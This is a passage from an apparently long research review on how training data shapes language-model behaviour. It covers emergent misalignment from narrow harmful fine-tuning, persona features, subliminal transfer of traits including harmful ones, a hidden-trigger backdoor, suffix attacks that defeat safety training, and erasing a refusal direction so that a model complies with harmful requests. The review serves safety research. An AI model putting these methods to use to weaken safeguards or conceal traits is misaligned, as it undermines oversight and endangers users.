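| What might explain the contribution? | A close reading of the text, with rival explanations in mind | Whether the model really depends on the pattern that people notice |
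| Does the explanation predict new cases? | Predictions tested on fresh evidence | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that changes only the data in question and measures side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the result applies elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

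The proposed test is more useful for planning the next model than for investigating an existing one. Text that was essential for an early step in learning may be useless to a model that has already taken that step. A rule for choosing data could therefore perform best in the test without making it any clearer where an existing model's behaviour came from.

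## Which fine-tuning examples cause a broad change in behaviour?

Attribution scores are easier to check on fine-tuning data than on a pre-training corpus, because researchers can filter a small dataset and retrain on it dozens of times. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area starts to behave harmfully in many others. This is a good test case because researchers know exactly what is in the fine-tuning data, and it contains no examples of the broader harmful behaviour they want to explain.

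Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the requests gave an educational reason for wanting it, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change.

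Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. They also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers. They suspect that the training drew on a representation of misbehaviour the model already had, because a score contains far less information than a written example.

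### A persona learned in pre-training

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate characters in order to predict its pre-training text, which includes villains, swindlers and people giving bad advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on bad car advice can then lower the loss by strengthening a character who would give that advice, which also strengthens the character's other habits.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. They trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pre-training text and found the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after misaligned fine-tuning. They then steered the model along each of these features and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

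The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the ordinary test.

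These experiments are good evidence about the mechanism, but they don't show which documents created the feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for these documents. They found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Steering along one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The researchers then ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated the features. The top pages contained villainous characters, domination and mockery.

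Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, even after a language model had turned them into answers to matching questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers almost a third of the time. GPT-4o-mini also wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same pages. After fine-tuning on these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and remained mostly coherent. With pairs inspired by random pages, the rate was 4.0%. Both the subject matter and the way it was written therefore contributed to the misalignment.

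Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. They describe their tracing as correlational. The developers have not released the models' pre-training data, so the pages came from a substitute corpus. Nobody pre-trained a model without such pages to test whether it could still become misaligned in this way.

### Evidence against a single evil persona

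In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the centre of that data. They measured each test question's distance from the centre using the model's activations before the fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. These results count against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil character, because the model should then misbehave on all kinds of questions.

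The −0.73 correlation probably makes single answers look more predictable than they are, because it describes averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where the correlation was strongest. The form of the training data also matters. When the researchers wrote the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment was about half as common on average.

Their most direct evidence against one shared mechanism comes from a model they trained on bad medical advice. Removing a direction associated with its misalignment lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. They then took the corresponding direction from a copy of the same model trained on insecure code and removed it from the medical model, which raised the medical model's rate to 15.3%. The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest several mechanisms, since no fine-tuned model's mix of misbehaviours matched the mix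 produced by any single feature.

These results fit a modest version of the persona explanation. Models seem to inherit several relevant features from earlier training, and the fine-tuning data affects which of them grow stronger and on which questions. Li, Dai and colleagues did not test where the features came from, but they made their predictions using only the model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning, which supports the idea that earlier training shapes how the harm spreads.

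### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

Researchers had usually treated the harmful examples in such a dataset as interchangeable. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They took OLMo 3 7B after its supervised fine-tuning stage and fine-tuned it further on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model rate the answers for misalignment.

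To score the training examples, they needed a query gradient that represented misalignment in general rather than one particular answer. They took the gradient of each sampled answer and weighted it by how far the answer's rating was from the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore had weights of opposite sign, which cancelled features common to both, such as being in English. They compared the combined gradient with each training example's gradient using EK-FAC, the curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues used.

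Finally, they removed a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned the model again, 12 times for each way of choosing which ones to remove. The table also includes WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | about 45% |
| Without a random fifth | about 45% |
| Without the most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Without the least influential fifth | almost 55% |
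| Without the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| Without the fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

The misalignment rate rose to almost 55% even though every example the researchers removed was bad advice. These examples were holding misalignment down when mixed with more influential ones. Yet a model fine-tuned only on the least influential tenth still became misaligned, at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than with a random tenth. Fine-tuning on the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points higher than with a random tenth. Whether an example raises or lowers misalignment can therefore depend on the rest of the dataset, as happens with whole training stages.

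A random 5% of the examples, or about 300, produced at least as much misalignment as the full set. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% the researchers chose. Training on 1% of the examples hardly changed the model unless the researchers repeated those examples to keep the number of training updates the same. With this repetition, the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1% produced very little.

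The influential examples were often flatly and confidently wrong. One told an aspiring copywriter to skip all courses and rely on a spellchecker. An example with a low influence score recommended a beginners' Excel class to someone who wanted rigorous training in risk analysis, which is poor advice but not absurd. Ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing examples by those ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. An example's influence may also partly reflect how well it teaches the narrow task. Models trained only on the least influential fifth gave harmful career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full set.

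Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which seems to conflict with that result. The two results may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues compared whole datasets and counted absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers.

In a further test, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice to separate how harmful an example looks from how much it changes the model. WildGuard distinguished good advice from bad almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. But removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked most influential left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful. Yu and colleagues had similarly found, in work on facts, that removing the most influential examples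 did more damage than removing the examples that stated the facts.

### Influence depends on the starting model

Paulo and colleagues also scored the examples with models from the Qwen and Llama families, all of which became misaligned when trained on the same data. The examples that mattered were only partly the same from model to model. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from different fine-tuning runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance differences between runs explain only part of the variation between models.

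Retraining gave the same result. When the researchers retrained OLMo on data filtered with another model's scores, misalignment usually changed less than when they used OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families.

The influence formula shows why this can happen. Its two gradients and its curvature matrix all depend on the weights, so the same text has a different influence in a different model. Suppose one model gives a bad answer a probability of 20% and another gives it 80%. With the usual loss, the gradient is proportional to 1 minus this probability, so it is four times as large in the first model, other things being equal. The gradient may also point in a different direction, because the models may represent the answer differently.

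Whether an example causes misalignment therefore depends on the model and its history as well as on the example. The experiment does not show how much of this dependence is due to pre-training, because the models also differ in size, architecture and earlier fine-tuning. To find out, researchers would have to compare the influential examples in two models that differ only in their pre-training text.

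An example's influence also changes during fine-tuning. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of secure and insecure code with those of harmful answers from misaligned models. If the scores were random, an insecure example would rank above a secure one 50% of the time.

| Model that computed the gradients | Before the insecure code | After the insecure code |
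|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 43% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55% | 60% |

In Mistral, the link between flawed code and harmful answers did not show up at first but was strong afterwards. In Qwen, it was weak throughout. When the researchers used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers, the figure fell to 25%, so secure code usually ranked higher than flawed code. They did no retraining in this part of the work, and the scores show only that the gradients are similar.

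Some influence does transfer between models. Reddy and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to search the 939,343 examples of Tülu 3 for ones whose gradients resembled those of unsafe answers. They removed the top 20% and trained three other models on the rest. They attacked each model by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, full data | After removing by gradient | After removing by a language model's safety rating |
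|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 48% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general weakening of safety is a more direct effect than emergent misalignment, and so would be less specific to one model. More filtering did not always help. In the Llama model, removing 40% of the data, chosen by gradient, brought the success rate back to 39%.

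### Replacing the query with a concept

An ordinary influence query is a particular string of words, so a training text can rank highly just because it shares phrases with that string. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query with a direction in the model's activations that stands for a concept such as "evil". This direction can be a persona vector, which Chen and others introduced in 2025. They compute it by taking the model's average activations when it is instructed to be evil and subtracting its average activations when it is instructed to be kind.

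For a test input x, the strength of the concept is v · a(x), where a(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer. Putting its gradient in the place of the query gradient gives

influence of z on the concept = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This estimates how much more strongly the concept would appear in the model's activations on x if z had slightly more weight in training.

The formula is as expensive to compute as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper methods from it. Let Jₓ and J_z describe how the activations on x and on z change with the weights, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations on z. By the chain rule, the influence equals

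−vᵀ Jₓ H⁻¹ J_zᵀ g

Replacing the curvature matrix H with the identity matrix gives −vᵀ Jₓ J_zᵀ g, and treating the product Jₓ J_zᵀ as the identity too leaves

−v · g

The vector −g points the way the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. The researchers replace it with the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the model's own answer to the same prompt:

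projection difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Leaving out the model's own answer, which takes time to generate, gives the simplest method:

vector filter = v · a(training answer)

On 1,000 examples, the running times were:

| Method | Seconds | Needs gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 | Yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes |
| Projection difference | 142 | No |
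| Vector filter | 57 | No |

The vector filter is therefore about 20 times faster, while Concept Influence itself saves no time. The real gap is larger, because the times for the gradient methods don't include preparing the inverse curvature.

One of these approximations treats the product Jₓ J_zᵀ as the identity. This discards information about how training on one text carries over to another, which is the central question in emergent misalignment, and it removes the test question from the calculation. By the last step, the score measures only how strongly an answer expresses the concept and no longer estimates an effect of training.

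An example's effect can also depend on how the model would have answered without training on it. Suppose one flattering training answer scores 6 on a sycophancy direction, and the model's own answer would have scored 5.5. Another training answer scores 4, and the model's own would have scored 1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although it would teach the model almost nothing new. The projection difference gives them 0.5 and 3, which reverses the order. Qwen2.5-7B was already somewhat sycophantic, which may be why the projection difference reduced its sycophancy more than the other methods did on two of the four datasets.

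Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, again by removing examples and retraining. For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute did well on bad medical advice and extreme opinions but much worse on mistaken solutions to school mathematics problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Training on wrong arithmetic can make a model behave in evil ways, even though the arithmetic itself does not look evil. A method that searches for text resembling the behaviour is therefore least reliable when the cause is hardest to guess.

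Resemblance was often enough for filtering ordinary data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, a small share of which are toxic. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on everything (67) and a lower score for evil answers (0.8 instead of 2.3).

### What is lost by choosing the concept first

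With Concept Influence, researchers choose a concept in advance, which determines the aspect of an answer that the method explains. Kowal and colleagues compared it with an ordinary influence function, using an answer that encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence function picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence picked out data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

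The choice also limits what the analyst can find. The analyst has to assume that one direction in the activations represents the behaviour and remains valid in the model under study. This assumption can fail badly. When Li, Dai and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, the model's behaviour got worse. The retraining tests only partly guard against this problem, because the researchers chose the concept direction and the answer ratings to measure the same trait. An example that made the model less honest without making it more evil could get a low score, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

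Some methods find the concept after training. Wang and colleagues ranked their features by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning data, without using any questions about misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. Kowal and colleagues tried a similar idea on a 33-million-weight model with a hidden trigger that made it produce hostile text. They used the features that were new after fine-tuning as concepts. Ranking the training examples by these concepts put those containing the trigger close to the top, and the cause was then visible in their text.

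### A cause that readers cannot see in the data

In 2025, Cloud and others reported an effect called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student also came to prefer owls. Training on the teacher's code or written reasoning had the same effect, and harmful traits could also pass to the student. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student had started from the same model.

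Cloud and others also proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version assumes that the teacher has the weights θ + δ, where θ is the student's starting point and δ is a small change made by earlier training. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J describes how the output changes with the weights. If the student reduces half the squared difference, its first step of size η is

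change in the student's weights = η JᵀJδ

The dot product of this step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or perpendicular to that direction, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because δ is then not a small change to the student. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer.

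In the owl experiment, however, the teacher had the same weights as the student and got its preference from an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction acts largely like a fixed direction added to the model's activations. This direction makes the teacher favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar direction, so it comes to favour owls too.

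When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the trait hardly transferred. Across 16 animals, the preferences that passed to the student were mostly those the direction could produce in the original model. The same direction affected numbers differently in different models, which would explain why the trait does not usually pass between them. In these experiments, the trait transferred only when the researchers trained small added matrices, not when they trained all the weights, so it is unclear how much the effect matters in ordinary full fine-tuning.

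Subliminal learning limits what anyone can predict by reading the data. The same file of numbers can make one model prefer owls but not another, because the effect depends on both the numbers and the model's starting weights. An inspector who reads only the file would have to make the same prediction for both models, and would be wrong about one of them. Better filters for harmful content cannot solve this, because the inspector would also need the model.

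Scoring individual examples may not help much either. Blank and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 examples. If each example pushes the student slightly in the same direction, the examples are as redundant as 50 documents that state the same fact. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes the need for large datasets to noise in recovering the teacher's direction, since a barely noticeable error in a single gradient can dominate the final result. Correcting for curvature brought the recovered direction much closer to the teacher's. The inverse matrix in an influence function also corrects for curvature.

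Researchers have had more success with particular tokens and with whole datasets. Schrodi and others traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different output. Finding these tokens requires some idea of what the preference might be.

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid that requirement by comparing several datasets from one teacher. They fine-tune the same starting model on each dataset separately and record the weight changes. The trait should contribute about equally to every change, while the contribution from task-specific skills should vary. Their method divides the average change in each direction by its variance across the datasets. For example, a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, while a skill with an average of 5 and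 a variance of 4 scores 1.25.

They tested the method on preferences for animals in Qwen2.5-7B. They calculated the direction from nine datasets and applied it to a model trained on a tenth dataset. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the task. Amplifying the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator could discover the trait without knowing what to look for.

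The method always returns some direction, so an investigator has to check whether it represents a trait. The method also requires several varied datasets from the same teacher, all carrying the trait to a similar degree. In the experiments, the teacher had the same instruction every time. A trait that appeared only in response to a trigger might not be present to a similar degree in every dataset, and Egan and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

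## What can probes and causal tracing say about where a behaviour came from?

Retraining and attribution both require training data, which outsiders rarely have. Probes and causal tracing need only a finished model and some text to run through it, so researchers can use them on any model with downloadable weights. Both tools provide evidence about how a model produces a behaviour, so a claim about where the behaviour came from needs further support.

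### What a probe measures

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations indicate that a sentence is true. She collects a few thousand sentences labelled true or false, runs each one through the model and saves the activations at one layer, usually those for the last token. She then trains a small classifier on most of the saved activations and tests it on the rest. The model itself doesn't change. A common choice of classifier is logistic regression:

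P(true) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, the classifier learns w and b, and σ converts any number into a probability.

A probe's high accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. For example, a layer might have two activations, only the first of which affects anything later in the model. If the second is 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, a probe can be right every time, but changing that activation would not affect the output. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

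A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these random labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

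| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the same probe could learn almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

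Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning produce the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

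Selectivity scores can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that was the most selective by other tests, but its 74% score on random labels made it look the least selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. A control task can help show that a model has learned something, but it doesn't show when the model learned it.

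### Causal tracing on one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt, and the researcher saves the activations at every token and layer.
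2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer identify the subject well, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back the clean activations at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of that site is

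P(Seattle) in the restored run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a similar prompt, the probability of "Seattle" was 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted run. If restoring one site raised it to, say, 40%, that site would have recovered about 43% of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the sites that matter.

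Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, most of the effect came from the MLP layers, which process each token separately, rather than the attention heads. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

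Causal tracing changes the activations, so unlike a probe, it tests whether they affect the answer. But it does not show which weights hold what the model has learned. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, point out that patching an activation replaces all the information that had reached that point from earlier layers. A strong effect at layer 15 could therefore mean that layer 15 retrieves the fact, or that it passes on what an earlier layer retrieved.

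### Where a trace points and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal with ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts which layer is best to edit, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised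 this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failure at the last layer. But an edit that succeeds at almost any layer is poor evidence of where the original fact was stored. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing and edit success with other models, datasets and editing methods. Tracing did help to predict success when they changed the task to resemble tracing, by editing the model to give the correct answer despite a noisy subject. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

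More recent work gives mixed evidence on how reliable the locations are. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, reworded prompts about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris and found that the strongest site in GPT-2 XL moved between layers 12, 16 and 20. They tried only a few prompts, to demonstrate a software tool. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) repeated a causal search four times for knowledge about each of three hazardous subjects. The rankings of the model's components were similar but not identical between runs, and some runs for different subjects also resembled each other.

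Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee a useful location either. In two language models that generate text by filling in masked words, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between causal tracing and two other ways of locating facts. Tracing matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly in one of the models, LLaDA, but the paper concludes that this match depends on the model. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports success in combining tracing with tests that transplanted weights in models that process both images and text. The layers it identified were important for making a model forget particular people without forgetting much else.

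Testing whether a method finds the right weights requires knowing in advance which weights those are. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue in *LACUNA* that comparing one localisation method with another shows only whether they agree, so they chose the location themselves. They continued the pre-training of OLMo models on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups, and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three methods for making models forget, and measured how well the sizes and directions of the resulting weight changes distinguished the right weights from the others. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods scored 0.515, while a method that was given the right weights scored 0.915.

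Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing, although one of the three methods edits layers suggested by earlier tracing work. Details scattered over random weights may also be harder to find than facts a model has learned normally. Still, the method with the best score removed the email addresses almost as well as the one given their location, so changing a behaviour doesn't show that someone has found the weights behind it.

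Even the mechanism may have more than one correct description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. For a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true, they found many sub-networks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and more than one algorithm that passed the standard causal tests. How far this applies to large language models, where nobody can check every candidate, is uncertain.

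### Why one finished model does not settle its history

Suppose, though, that a probe or a trace described the mechanism perfectly. There would still be a gap between that description and the model's history, which a short argument makes clear:

1. The result of a probe or a trace depends only on the finished model and on the inputs and labels that the researcher supplies.
2. Different training histories can produce models that are the same in the respects the tool measures.
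3. For two such models the results are the same, so they cannot show which history a model had.

The first premise follows from how the tools work. A model with a single weight w, which it predicts for every input, illustrates the second. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a target y is w − y. A batch with the targets 1 and 3 and a batch with the targets 2 and 2 both have an average gradient of w − 2. Training on either batch therefore changes the weight identically at every step, so the developer's choice of batch can't be recovered from the final weight.

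Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) replaced batches of a neural network's training data with other batches that produced nearly the same update. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, they argue that the weights alone therefore cannot prove that a developer did not use a particular example.

Exact matches are hard to find in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, for one training step in linear regression, the examples that could exactly replace a given example form a set of measure zero. Such examples exist, but someone choosing at random would almost never find one. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) that existing substitutions often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between computers, so an inspector could detect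 them. The inspector would need the saved checkpoints and the batches for each step, not just the finished model.

The argument also holds for models with different weights. A probe's accuracy is one number, and a trace is a grid of perhaps a few hundred numbers, so models can easily produce the same results even when billions of their weights differ.

Suppose one developer leaves pages about the Space Needle's location in the pre-training corpus, while another removes them all and teaches the model the location in fine-tuning. Both models answer "Seattle" when asked where the Space Needle is, and a probe for the city may well succeed on both.

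Causal tracing might not distinguish pre-training from fine-tuning either. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the casts of invented films, so the facts could only have come from fine-tuning. They then ran the base model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at selected tokens. Switching at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while switching everywhere except those two places restored almost none. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects at the subject's name and the last token, for facts from pre-training. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it gives no reason to think that a fact's position shows the stage at which the model learned it.

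In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. When they probed the model afterwards, its activations for such claims often resembled those for real knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, remained distinguishable. That difference seems to depend on how badly a claim fits the model's other knowledge, so it may not indicate that the claim came from fine-tuning.

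### Do different histories leave marks?

One could object that the second premise is too pessimistic, because real histories might usually leave detectable differences even if two histories could in principle produce the same measurements. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Fresh in memory*. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced the names with invented ones, so that the model could not connect the new names with anything from pre-training. They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another.

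A linear probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not been trained on. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence did not fully explain this. After the researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained on mixed data from the start showed no such effect.

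Training order can therefore leave a trace in a model, but the probe could find it only because the researchers knew the order and used it as labels. An investigator with a single model of unknown history would have to get such labels from other models, or from other facts in the same model, whose histories are known. The first premise of the argument would then no longer describe her method, because the labels add information about history that the finished model lacks.

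The reference set would also have to resemble the model under investigation. The direction that represented training order was roughly the same in four fine-tuning runs, but all four started from the same pre-trained model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that this direction would differ between models trained from scratch on different data. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of 5 also made that group look more recent, so a fact that was common in pre-training might resemble one learned later. The experiments covered only the order of fine-tuning data, and nobody has shown that such a probe can separate pre-training facts from fine-tuning facts.

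Interpreting the results of even a good probe would require an estimate of what share of the facts was learned in each stage of training. Suppose the probe flags 90% of the facts learned in fine-tuning and wrongly flags 10% of those learned in pre-training. If half of the facts under investigation came from fine-tuning, 90% of the flagged facts did. If only 1% came from fine-tuning, about 8% of the flagged facts did.

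Some differences in training may be almost undetectable with a simple test. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the weight changes caused by their restricted training. It scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing, even though they knew exactly which weights each group of personal details had changed.

### Running the same tools on the base model

A base model is a direct record of one point in the history. If researchers run the same probe or trace on a base model and on a fine-tuned version of it, they can see what was already there when fine-tuning began. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this for facts, truthfulness and refusal, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. (Other methods, such as crosscoders, compare the two models' activations directly.)

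For facts, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model to label each one true or false. They copied activations from the true statement's run into the false statement's run and mapped how far the answer moved towards "true" at each site. Across seven datasets, the maps for Llama's base model and its official Instruct version had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998. The researchers set the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so the correlations mainly reflect the strongest sites. The effect at individual sites still differed between the two models by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

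Du and colleagues also copied activations between the base model and the fine-tuned model. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned model, but those from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning keeps the base model's way of representing facts and adds new ways of representing them.

In one study, researchers found a direction for truthfulness in a base model and in its Instruct version by subtracting the average activations on false statements from those on true statements. A probe that used the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's activations about as well as one that used the Instruct model's own direction, and their accuracies differed by less than 4 percentage points on each of six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the Instruct model's answers about as effectively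 as using its own. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it shows that the fine-tuned model still responds to a direction that existed before fine-tuning.

The result for refusal was different. The researchers erased a refusal direction while the Instruct model responded to 100 harmful requests, and added it while the model responded to 100 harmless ones. They counted the responses that began with phrases such as "I can't".

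| Direction applied to Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Harmful requests refused after erasing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| From a Tulu model, fine-tuned from the same base | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

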